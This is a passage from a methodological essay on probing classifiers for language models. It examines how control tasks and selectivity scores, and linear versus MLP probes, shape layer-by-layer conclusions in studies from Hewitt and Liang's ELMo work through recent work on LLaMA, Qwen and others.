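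Weight decay could produce probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity, especially for dependency edges, but only at certain strengths, which researchers must find by trial and error. A strength of 0.1 raised the selectivity of the one-layer dependency MLP from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%.

Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it improved the part-of-speech MLP's accuracy on both the real and the control task, but selectivity fell slightly. It worked better on the simpler probes, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference for part of speech but helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

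Hewitt and Liang observe that researchers usually regularise a probe to narrow the gap between its training and test scores, and that this is not enough to make it selective. This may be because a control task gives each word the same label in training and test. A probe that memorises the label of "cat" in training will also be right about "cat" in the test set, so this kind of memorisation needn't create a gap between the two scores.

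The tuned settings weaken one argument for using MLPs, which is that they can extract some information about syntax trees from ELMo that a bilinear probe cannot. Hewitt and Liang infer this from the MLPs' higher accuracy. With default settings, the one-layer MLP finds 3.3 percentage points more of the dependency edges than the bilinear probe. With tuned settings, it finds slightly fewer, 90.5% against 91.0%. Only the two-layer MLP still outperforms the bilinear probe, at 92.8%, so it is the only tuned probe that supports the inference, and it is also the least selective of the three.

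There is no fixed rule for trading accuracy against selectivity. Hewitt and Liang chose the tuned bilinear probe over the version with dropout, which was 0.6 points less accurate but had more than twice the selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang also checked whether selective and unselective probes make different mistakes. They trained ten linear probes and ten MLPs to tag parts of speech and inspected the errors by hand. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the corpus counts "rental" as an adjective. But they often tagged singular names ending in *s*, such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suggest that an MLP has enough capacity to detect two clues, a plural-looking ending and a proper name, and combine them into the wrong tag. If so, the mistake reflects the probe more than ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that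 the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall and is therefore less likely to mislead. The overall accuracies, 97.3% and 97.2%, are too close to give either argument much support.

### Comparing ELMo's two layers

Peters and colleagues, and several later researchers, had tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They added an untrained baseline, which passes ELMo's word embeddings through an LSTM with random weights. This baseline mixes in context from the rest of the sentence but has learned nothing from that context. They used default settings for all the probes. The control column here is accuracy on the real task minus selectivity.

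| Task | Probe | Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| | | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | | Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| | MLP | Untrained | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| | | Layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | | Layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | Untrained | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
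| | | Layer 1 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| | | Layer 2 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |
| | MLP | Untrained | 86.5 | 95.5 | −9.0 |
| | | Layer 1 | 92.5 | 93.5 | −1.0 |
| | | Layer 2 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 1.4 |

A more powerful probe flattens the curve of accuracy on the real tasks. For dependency edges, accuracy ranges from 79.9% to 89.7% with the bilinear probe, a spread of 9.8 points, and from 86.5% to 92.5% with the MLP, a spread of 6.0. The three stages keep the same order. For part of speech, the spread shrinks from 0.9 points with the linear probe to 0.3 with the MLP. The order also changes, with the untrained baseline last under the linear probe and layer 2 last under the MLP.

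The bilinear probe found 89.7% of dependency edges from layer 1 in this comparison but 89.0% in the earlier experiment, with nominally the same settings. Differences of less than a percentage point may therefore be no larger than the variation between training runs, at least on this task.

Real accuracy and selectivity rank the two layers differently for part of speech. With the linear probe, layer 1 has the higher accuracy, 97.2% against 96.6%, but layer 2 has the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. To see where the reversal comes from, let A be real accuracy, C control accuracy and S selectivity. Since S = A − C at each layer,

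S_2 − S_1 = (A_2 − A_1) − (C_2 − C_1)

The change in selectivity is the change in real accuracy minus the change in control accuracy. For the linear part-of-speech probe this gives

5.4 = −0.6 − (−6.0) = −0.6 + 6.0

The same calculation for all four combinations of task and probe shows what happens between layer 1 and layer 2:

| Task and probe | Change in real accuracy | Change in control accuracy | Change in selectivity |
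|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | −0.6 | −6.0 | +5.4 |
| Part of speech, MLP | −0.3 | −4.6 | +4.3 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | −5.2 | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| Dependency edges, MLP | −3.0 | −5.4 | +2.4 |

Real accuracy falls in every row, so any rise in selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on the control task. For part of speech, layer 2 is more selective only because word identity is harder to read there. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 was more selective for all their probes on both tasks, but the bilinear probe is a slight exception in their results.

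The same linear part-of-speech probe has control accuracies ranging from 65.2% to 75.7% across the comparison, and this variation comes from the activations. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached the same conclusion after finding that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights.

### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

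Hewitt and Liang propose that part-of-speech probes use word identity as a feature, and that it is easier to extract from layer 1 because that layer is closer to the input. Layer 1's small lead in accuracy would then reflect better access to the words, not a better representation of grammar. The fall in control accuracy supports the claim that words are harder for a probe to identify at layer 2, but it does not establish that the part-of-speech probe relied on word identity. The control score comes from a separate probe trained on different labels, so it shows what a probe of that kind can memorise, not what the part-of-speech probe did. Hewitt acknowledges in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that the result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not confirm it, and that it "merely reopens the question".

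A probe could also use information about individual words without being able to identify them. Suppose layer 2 no longer separates "cat" from "dog" but still marks both as words that are usually nouns. Control accuracy would fall, since the two words have unrelated random labels. A part-of-speech probe could still use each word's typical tag, as it might at layer 1. A low control score therefore doesn't prove that the probe has switched to using context.

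Higher selectivity alone also doesn't make layer 2 the better representation. A hypothetical layer with 90% real accuracy and 40% control accuracy would have a selectivity of 50, far above either ELMo layer, but a probe trained on it would make about three times as many tagging errors as one trained on either ELMo layer. For part of speech, real accuracy barely changes from layer to layer, while control accuracy varies by several points, so selectivity rises mostly where control accuracy falls.

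Selectivity gives real and control accuracy equal weight, but the tasks don't require this. The layers could instead be ranked by A − λC, where λ is the weight on control accuracy. With the linear part-of-speech probe, layer 2 would rank first for any λ above 0.1, which is the 0.6-point gap in real accuracy divided by the 6.0-point gap in control accuracy. On dependency edges, λ would have to exceed 0.56 with the MLP probe and 1.11 with the bilinear probe. The part-of-speech reversal therefore holds under almost any weighting, because the difference in real accuracy is so small, while the ranking for dependency edges depends on the weight.

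In other data, the control barely affects the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues plotted scores against training time instead of depth, and found that control scores barely changed as the Pythia models trained. For properties such as part of speech, the selectivity curve was therefore nearly the real-accuracy curve shifted down by a constant. Readers can't tell from selectivity alone whether the control changed the curve's shape, so researchers should report both real and control accuracy.

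Hewitt and Liang argue that layer 2 of ELMo has learned something about part of speech, even though an MLP scores 97.0% on it and 97.1% on the untrained baseline. Their evidence is that selectivity is higher at layer 2, by 7.2 points with the MLP and 10.8 with the linear probe. They reason that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe needs something else that ELMo has learned in order to score as well there. This is a reasonable inference, but it faces the same difficulty about typical tags, which a layer may preserve after individual words have become hard to tell apart. Pimentel and colleagues think the nearly equal scores show that the MLP was too weak. In their view, the linear probe's better result on layer 2 than on the baseline shows only that the information may be easier to access there.

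In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues tried a different control. They gave a linear probe the word's embedding along with the layer's vector and measured how much the layer added. On detailed English part-of-speech tags, layer 1 added 0.21 bits and layer 2 added 0.20. When they instead subtracted the embedding's own score from each layer's score, the difference between the layers was larger, with 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. Most of layer 1's advantage therefore came from information already in the embedding, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but layer 1 still scored slightly higher.

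## What a control subtracts at each layer

The meaning of selectivity depends on how the researcher made the control labels. Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random label. Later studies have permuted the real labels across examples, moved whole sequences of labels from one text to another, or given each position in a text its own random label. They all call the result selectivity. Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing studies, but they define a control task only as random labels on the inputs and do not distinguish these designs.

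The designs differ in what a probe can exploit to predict the control labels:

| Control labels | What can predict them on test data | Should the control score vary with depth? |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per word type | Which word it is, if the word also occurs in training | Yes, if words become easier or harder to identify |
| Real labels permuted across examples | Only the overall label frequencies, if test examples are new | Not through any information in the layer, but overfitting can vary |
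| Whole label sequences moved to other texts | Position, if some labels are more common at some positions | Only if position becomes easier or harder to read |
| One random label per position | Exact position | Yes, if position becomes easier or harder to read |

Subtracting a control score that is the same at every layer lowers the whole curve by that amount without moving its peaks, but subtracting one that changes with depth can move them.

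### Random labels for each word

The control task gives each word type one random label, so a probe's control score depends on how easily it can identify words. On ELMo, this score fell enough from the first layer to the second that subtracting it reversed the two layers' ranking for parts of speech. *Probing via Prompting* objects to control tasks because of this dependence.

The paper compares three ways of predicting part-of-speech tags from GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019. Two are ordinary probes, one linear and one an MLP. The third, a prompted probe, gives the model a sentence followed by the word to be tagged, and takes the answer from the model's own next-token probabilities for a set of new symbols that stand for the tags. GPT-2's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only a prefix, equivalent to 200 artificial tokens, that comes before the sentence. The paper tested all three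 on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights (figures in percentages and percentage points):

| Probe | GPT-2 weights | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| MLP | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Linear | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Prompted | Random | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | Random | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
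| Linear | Random | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

The prompted probe has the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model, but it seems to learn the least by itself. When the model's weights are random, the prompted probe's accuracy on the real task is barely above the 12.58% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP still reaches 47.89%.

To explain the contradiction, the paper questions the control-task assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell for all three probes when the weights were random, from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prompted probe. The assumption seems to follow from the fact that a representation cannot contain random labels, but if it were true, a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever activations it receives.

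Control accuracy depends on the representation, as the ELMo results also show, and selectivity arguably needs a control with this property. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the layer's activations distinguish the words. The amount of memorisation to discount therefore differs between layers, and only a control on the same layer can measure it. A baseline with random weights measures how well the probe can memorise from different activations.

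For the prompted probe, that baseline is a poor guide to how much the probe can learn. GPT-2 could not have learned the random labels during its own training, so the prefix must have learned them, helped by the trained model's ability to identify words. The 74.48% accuracy on these labels suggests that the prompted probe can learn a lot when the model is trained. The paper suggests that the probe's accuracy collapses on random weights because a trained prefix may act like extra modules inside the model's layers, which would be hard to train when the layers produce only noise.

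This reply defends selectivity as a way to compare probes on one layer, where the representation is fixed. Selectivity is harder to interpret across layers, because the task score and the control score can both change. Even the comparison of probes in *Probing via Prompting* involves different layers. Its linear probe receives only the last layer's activations, while its MLP receives a weighted mix of all 12 layers, so some of the 21-point gap between their control scores may come from the layers instead of the form of the probe. Every probe also got only one pass through the training data. The low control scores on random weights show that words are hard to identify after one pass, but the activations may still contain the information needed to identify them.

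### Permuted labels on new words

A researcher can also shuffle the real labels among the examples. If every example is a different word, each word type gets one random label, much as in Hewitt and Liang's control. But if none of the test words occur in training, the control does not measure memorisation.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 psycholinguistic features. Many of these features are human ratings of single words, such as how concrete or pleasant a word is. Others include how often a word occurs and how quickly people recognise it. Five of the models are encoders, which use context on both sides of a word as BERT does, and five are decoders, left-to-right models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For each feature and layer, they trained a linear regression with weight decay on part of a random sample of 4,000 words and tested it on the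 rest. They then repeated the procedure with permuted labels.

The control R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so selectivity was higher than the raw R², as it was for Wang and colleagues. A short calculation shows where the negative values come from. Suppose the labels have an average of zero and a variance of σ², and let ŷ be the control probe's prediction for a test word. The prediction has nothing to do with that word's permuted label, so the average squared error is σ² plus the average of ŷ². This gives

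R²_control ≈ 1 − (σ² + mean(ŷ²)) / σ² = −mean(ŷ²) / σ²

selectivity = R²_real − R²_control ≈ R²_real + mean(ŷ²) / σ²

A control probe that has fitted noise in its training data makes predictions that stray from the average, so its R² is negative. Subtracting this negative R² to compute selectivity raises the score most at the layers where the probe overfits most.

Overfitting also lowers the real score, so adding something back gives a better idea of what the probe could achieve with more data. But the correction is rough. The control tends to overstate how much overfitting lowers the real score, because real labels are partly predictable and leave the probe less noise to fit than permuted labels, which are pure noise. The amount of overfitting can also vary between layers for reasons unrelated to the feature. For example, the same weight-decay penalty constrains a probe less on a layer with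 larger activations.

In the encoders, the adjustment changes where the best layers are. Tikhomirova and Wulff report how often the last fifth of the layers contains the best layer for a feature, and how far scores there fall below the best layer on average:

| Last fifth of the layers | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best layers, by raw R² | 29.66% | 0.52% |
| Share of best layers, by selectivity | 7.41% | 0.86% |
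| Average drop from the best layer, in raw R² | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| Average drop from the best layer, in selectivity | 0.054 | 0.070 |

If the best layers were spread evenly, 20% would fall in the last fifth. The encoders have more than that by raw R² and far less by selectivity. If a feature's best layer moves earlier under selectivity, its control R² must be lower at the earlier layer, which means the control probe overfitted more there. The raw curves also drop by an average of only 0.027 at the end, so a small change in the control can move the peak.

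Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that final layers substantially underrepresent psycholinguistic information that is accessible in earlier layers. Both measures support this conclusion for decoders, but the support is weaker for encoders because much of the apparent decline comes from the control.

The negative control scores can also make a curve look flatter. When the models read words in context, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its peak through large parts of the network. Subtracting a negative control score raises a layer's score, and raising every layer by the same amount increases these percentages. If two layers have raw scores of 0.40 and 0.50, the lower is 80% of the higher, but after adding 0.20 to both it is 86%.

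Other results in the study hardly depend on the control. For example, taking a word's activations from a sentence rather than from the word alone raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median raw R² by 0.106.

### Ten guesses among eight colours

When the labels are categories, a control on new words shows how well a probe can score by knowing the possible answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units on every second layer of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The 12 tasks include naming a country's capital, a word's first letter and an object's usual colour. The probe assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary, and its score is top-10 accuracy, which measures how often the right answer is among its ten most probable tokens.

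For the control, Nadaf gave each input a random answer from the same task and kept that answer across eight phrasings of the prompt. This resembles giving each word type a random label, but Nadaf also split the data so that no test input appears in training under any phrasing, which makes memorising the inputs useless.

On object colour, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 and the control probes between 0.88 and 0.99, with the control ahead in all six models. Nadaf explains that the task has only about eight colours, so a probe can do well by learning the common answers and ignoring the input. The scoring allows ten guesses, more than the number of colours, so a probe that ranks the colour words above all other tokens is right whenever the correct colour occurred in training. The real scores look like the result of such a rule. Four of the six are 0.882, which is 15/17. If the test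 set were a fifth of the task's 85 objects, it would contain 17, and two objects with colours that never occurred in training would limit the score to exactly 15/17.

Without the control, Nadaf would have wrongly counted object colour as readable in every model. But the control doesn't support Nadaf's stronger conclusion that nothing in the activations linked particular objects to their colours in a form the probes could recover. A probe that recovered each object's colour could score no higher than one that recovered only the fact that the answer was a colour, so this test could not have detected the difference.

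Control scores on the other tasks also seem to vary with the number of possible answers. Ten guesses among 26 letters would include the right one about 38% of the time, and the first-letter controls scored between 0.18 and 0.40. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model scored 0.912 on the real first-letter task and 0.346 on its control, so selectivity is good evidence that the probe used the input in this case.

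On the past tense, selectivity was close to zero in all six models because both probes failed, with the real probe never scoring above 0.056. Yet Nadaf could find the correct answer in the same models with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. At the best layer, its top-10 accuracy was between 0.63 and 1.00. The probe probably failed because most verbs have their own past-tense form, so the test answers were not in its training data. A selectivity of zero can therefore mean that the task was too easy to test the activations or too hard for the probe to learn.

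Learning the control labels doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new inputs, so the control score in this design should be roughly the same at every layer, although it will fluctuate because each task has only about 17 test inputs. Nadaf reports selectivity at the layer where the real probe scored highest, which slightly favours the real probe when both scores are noisy.

### Shuffled label sequences

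Jiang trained small models on three tasks in which every position in a sequence has a label and the labels follow a pattern over time. Depending on the task, the label is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, how many brackets are currently open, or the result of a series of reorderings of three objects. Shuffling individual labels would destroy any pattern linked to position, so Jiang moved each complete label sequence to a different input. This preserves how common each label is at each position.

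Position gives no help with odd and even counts of 1s. With brackets it helps considerably. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number, and position alone rules out about half of the possible answers. Jiang calculated how well a probe could do from position and compared this with the control probes, using ten shuffles and three training runs of each model (accuracies in percentages):

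| Task | Chance | Best guess from position | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.8–50.2 |
| Bracket depth | 9.1 | 24.2 | 24.2–24.3 |
| Reorderings | 16.7 | 17.7 | 17.5–17.9 |

The ranges cover all layers and architectures, and Jiang found no pattern by layer. For these tasks, the selectivity curve is the real curve moved down by a constant. Any rise in the real curve must come from something other than position.

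However, the control does not rule out other shortcuts. Jiang shows this with a related task, in which the label is the type of the innermost bracket still open after another has closed. A probe given only the count of each token so far scored 75%, where chance is 50%. Moving the label sequences to other inputs would break the link between these counts and the labels, so accuracy on the control would stay near 50%. Selectivity could then be high even if the activations contained nothing more useful than counts.

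Jiang controlled for this shortcut by changing the test data instead of the labels. The new test set matched examples so that neither the counts nor the last four tokens predicted the answer. Simple predictors based on these features scored exactly 50%, so a probe that scores higher must be using other information.

### Two controls for position

If the real labels depend on position, a researcher has to decide how much of that dependence the control should keep. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared two options on the same probes. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. They copied the activation vector of one token in the chain into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the vector positive if the model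 then answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often. A probe could therefore score well by detecting roughly where in the chain a vector came from, without distinguishing useful vectors from useless ones at the same point.

The origin control gives every position one random label and keeps the overall success rate the same. A probe that could decode the exact position could score almost perfectly by learning each position's label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its own success rate, so a probe can learn at most that some positions succeed more often than others. If all positions had the same success rate, knowing the position would not help the probe predict the shuffled labels.

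Mehrafarin and Konstas tested three late layers in each of two models on 25 reasoning tasks. The scores are AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model and layer | Real | Origin control | Selectivity (origin) | Within-position control | Selectivity (within-position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
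| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 0.819 | 0.625 | 0.194 | 0.551 | 0.267 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, layer 31 | 0.838 | 0.620 | 0.218 | 0.552 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 23 | 0.795 | 0.601 | 0.194 | 0.534 | 0.261 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 27 | 0.794 | 0.602 | 0.192 | 0.529 | 0.264 |

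The real probes do much better than either control, so position alone does not explain their success. But selectivity differs by about 0.07 between the two controls, and the best layer also depends on which control is used. In LLaMA, layer 29 is slightly ahead with the origin control and layer 31 with the within-position control. In Qwen, the best layer is 25 or 27. These leads are only a few thousandths, too small to justify preferring one layer. On one task, judging causes in short stories, Qwen's selectivity at layer 25 changes sign, from −0.021 with the origin control to 0.042 with the within-position control. The real probe scored only 0.524 there.

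The within-position control better matches the shortcut that worried Mehrafarin and Konstas, because it keeps the actual success rates. The origin control instead tests whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels for exact positions. Neither control score varies by more than 0.01 across the three layers tested in each model, but these are all late layers, so the scores could still change across the full network.

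### Before reading a selectivity curve

What a control measures depends both on what its labels preserve and on whether the test examples share words, inputs or positions with the training examples. A control that assigns each word a random label measures memorisation if the same words appear in the training and test sets, but if the test words are new, it measures overfitting or whether the probe has learned which answers are possible.

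The settings of the control probe matter too. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each control probe the weight-decay penalty they had chosen for the real probe. If a researcher instead chooses the penalty again for the random labels, the control probe may get a stronger one, and then some of the difference between the scores will come from the penalty.

The reader also needs the control score at every layer. If selectivity and real accuracy peak at different layers, the control score must be lower at the selectivity peak than at the accuracy peak, and the reader needs to know why. If the control gives each word a random label, the score is probably lower because words are harder to identify at that layer. If the control permutes the labels and the probe is a regression, the score may be lower only because the probe overfits more, which is not evidence that a stage of processing happens at that layer.

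## Linear and nonlinear probes on the same layers

If a researcher trains a linear probe and an MLP on the same activations, any difference between their curves comes from the probes. Let g_ℓ be the MLP's accuracy at layer ℓ minus the linear probe's. Between layers i and j,

change in MLP accuracy = change in linear accuracy + (g_j − g_i)

If the difference g between the MLP's score and the linear probe's is the same at every layer, the MLP's curve is the linear curve shifted up or down. If g is larger at the layers where the linear probe does badly, as it was for dependency edges in ELMo, the MLP's curve is flatter. Results from newer models fit these patterns less clearly.

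### Word identity in 19 models

Li and Subramani compared linear and nonlinear probes on 25 models and six languages, using nouns, verbs and adjectives from sentences with hand-checked grammatical labels. In the word identity task, the label is the word's lexeme, or dictionary word.

Their linear probe is a ridge regression. It learns to output 1 for the correct label and 0 for all the others, with a penalty on large weights, and its prediction is the label with the highest output. The best weights have an exact solution:

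W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X has one row of activations per word, Y marks each word's correct label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The MLP has 64 hidden units and a softmax output.

In English, linear accuracy falls with depth in every family of models. The table shows four of the 19 English models, with accuracy in percent at five depths:

| Model | Probe | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
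| BERT Base | Linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | MLP | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Linear | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| | MLP | 79.2 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Linear | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| | MLP | 97.6 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Linear | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| | MLP | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |

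In BERT Base, the MLP scores higher than the linear probe at every depth, and its curve falls by 28 points instead of 35. The difference between the probes' declines is larger in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Between a quarter and half of the way through that model, the linear probe loses 19 points and the MLP loses only 6. A researcher who saw only the linear probe's curve could easily conclude that the model discards the word's identity at this stage. The MLP's best score is also a quarter of the way through the model, while the linear probe's is at the start.

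The other two models don't fit the flattening claim. In Pythia, the MLP does worse than the linear probe at every depth, and its curve is steeper. In Llama, the two curves stay within about 6 points of each other until the last layer, where the MLP drops to 56.8%.

The MLP flattens the curve in most models only when the last layer is excluded. The difference between the scores at the best and worst depths is then smaller with the MLP than with the linear probe in 17 of the 19 English models, and the exceptions are two versions of Pythia. When the last layer is included, the difference is smaller in only 5. The MLP scores below the linear probe at the last layer in 13 models.

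An earlier version of the study, with 16 models, described accuracy as falling less with depth under the MLP than under the linear probe. But when a straight line is fitted to accuracy against depth, the slope it reports is less steep for the MLP in 7 models and steeper in 9. A straight line also fits some of these curves poorly. For GPT-2 Small's MLP curve, it explains less than 1% of the variation.

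### The MLP is not always the larger probe

Li and Subramani's MLP cannot imitate every linear probe, because everything it uses has to pass through 64 hidden units. It could therefore score below the linear probe even with unlimited data and perfect training. The linear probe has a separate set of weights for each lexeme. The English data contain 7,848 lexemes, and Llama's vectors contain 4,096 numbers. With one label per lexeme, the numbers of weights are

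linear: 4,096 × 7,848 ≈ 32.1 million

MLP: 64 × (4,096 + 7,848) ≈ 0.76 million

For inflection, which has only 8 labels in English, the linear probe has about 33,000 weights and the MLP about 263,000. The MLP is therefore eight times larger than the linear probe on inflection, but about forty times smaller on word identity. Weight counts are only a rough guide to capacity, since the MLP also has fewer weights than the linear probe on BERT Base and still outperforms it. But they do show that the word identity results are not a clean test of the effect of adding capacity.

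The probes also differ in how they are trained. Ridge regression minimises squared error, so when there are many labels it can miss some that a linear softmax probe could separate. Some of the MLP's advantage in BERT may therefore come from its softmax output rather than its hidden layer. A linear softmax probe on the same layers would distinguish the two explanations.

Ridge regression also has an exact solution, while MLP training can fail. On the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP identifies 7.5% of lexemes and the linear probe 53.0%. The same kind of MLP scored 70.5% a quarter of the model's depth earlier. A drop that large looks more like failed training than a property of GPT-2. The smaller drops at the end of Llama and Gemma could also come from training, or from the MLP's narrow hidden layer, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

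### Inflection and the random forest

The linear probes' curves for inflection are already almost flat, so the MLP can hardly flatten them further. Across the five depths, linear accuracy in the 19 English models stays between 89.7% and 98.2%. MLP accuracy is between 90.3% and 98.6%, apart from three scores, one of which is again on GPT-2 Small's last layer, at 83.7%.

The other two are at the start of Qwen2.5 1.5B and its instruction-tuned version. In the base model, the MLP scores 66.6% at the start and 95.6% a quarter of the way through the layers, while the linear probe goes from 91.3% to 96.9%. The MLP's jump in English probably comes from training the MLP, because the two probes agree to within a percentage point at the start in each of the other five languages. Seen alone, the MLP's curve could be misread as evidence that the model computes inflection in its early layers.

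The earlier version of the study also used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their accuracy for inflection was lower, between about 0.65 and 0.90, and it declined with depth, while the linear and MLP curves were nearly level. One plausible reason is that a decision tree usually tests one activation at a time. If later layers spread information about inflection over many activations, a linear probe can still recover it easily with a weighted sum, but a tree needs a long series of tests. Random forests are nonlinear and flexible, so capacity alone does not predict the slope of the curve, which also depends on whether the probe's form suits the way each layer stores the information.

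### Two versions of the linear separability gap

Li and Subramani summarise the difference between their probes in a number they call the linear separability gap. In the earlier version of the study, it was the difference in accuracy:

gap = MLP accuracy − linear accuracy

This gap was between 0.1 and 0.3 for word identity in most models and within about 0.02 of zero for inflection. They concluded that word identity becomes more nonlinear in deeper layers and inflection remains linear throughout.

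The revised version uses the difference in selectivity instead:

gap = MLP selectivity − linear selectivity

The new gap equals the old one minus the MLP's advantage on the control task. Subtracting that advantage can change the sign. These are the values halfway through three models, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Old gap (accuracy) | MLP's advantage on the control | New gap (selectivity) |
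|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, word identity | +14.3 | +20.8 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, word identity | +29.1 | +31.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, word identity | +6.1 | +12.8 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | +0.3 | +7.1 | −6.8 |

A large gap under the old definition, which compares accuracy, means the layer holds information the linear probe misses. A negative gap under the new definition, which compares selectivity, means the MLP's gain over the linear probe was larger on random labels than on real ones. Li and Subramani interpret negative values as a sign that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. The revised version still lists the finding that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but only the accuracy gap could support it. In BERT Base, the accuracy gap grows from 4.8 points at the start to 15.5 at three-quarters depth. The selectivity gap goes from −6.9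 to −3.0 over the same layers, so it never shows an MLP advantage.

For inflection, a negative gap is almost inevitable. Halfway through Llama, the linear probe already scores 97.4%, so the MLP can gain at most 2.6 points on the real task. The linear probe scores only 49.2% on the control, which leaves the MLP far more room to improve. If the MLP gains more than 2.6 points on the control's random labels, the gap will be negative even if the MLP predicts inflection perfectly.

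Using selectivity instead of accuracy also changes the shape of the inflection curves. With the linear probe on Llama, selectivity rises sharply enough to look like a stage boundary, from 4.1 points at the start to 51.6 at a quarter depth, mostly because control accuracy falls from 87.1% to 45.5% as individual words become harder to identify. Accuracy on the real task rises by only 5.9 points.

The starting value of linear selectivity depends heavily on the size of the vectors. For inflection, it is 34.8 points in BERT Base (768 dimensions), 13.1 in Gemma 2 2B (2,304) and 4.1 in Llama (4,096). Wider vectors give a linear probe more weights and so more room to memorise. Comparing selectivity between models therefore means comparing probes of different capacity, even when all are linear.

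### Is word identity only memorised?

Selectivity for word identity is low throughout the study, and Li and Subramani describe it as close to zero. They infer that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. In the earlier version, they wrote that models primarily memorise lexical relationships.

The control task makes this hard to establish. To predict its labels, a probe has to identify the word form, which is also most of the information it needs to predict the lexeme. The tasks differ only where a lexeme has several forms. For example, *walk* and *walked* share a label in the real task but usually have unrelated labels in the control. Selectivity for word identity therefore measures how much easier it is to group related forms than random ones.

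Chinese shows the problem most clearly because its words hardly change form. The data contain 11,184 lexemes and 11,237 forms, so the control task is almost the real task with the labels renamed. With linear probes on Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy falls from 90.5% a quarter of the way through the layers to 66.7% at the last layer. Selectivity stays within 0.3 points of zero throughout, as it would whether or not the probes were memorising.

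If this explanation is right, selectivity should be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme. The last column gives linear selectivity halfway through Qwen2.5 7B, in percentage points:

| Language | Lexemes | Word forms | Forms per lexeme | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,184 | 11,237 | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| German | 24,140 | 31,890 | 1.32 | 10.4 |
| English | 7,848 | 11,720 | 1.49 | 12.1 |
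| French | 13,804 | 24,485 | 1.77 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 20,943 | 59,830 | 2.86 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3,776 | 11,680 | 3.09 | 0.3 |

The first five languages follow the prediction exactly, but Turkish does not. Turkish has the smallest data set, with fewer than two occurrences per form, and its results are odd in other ways. The MLP has a selectivity of 12.8 points on the same layer. According to the study's text, Turkish linear accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.25, but the lowest linear score in its Turkish results is 0.53. The Turkish results are therefore weak evidence for or against the prediction.

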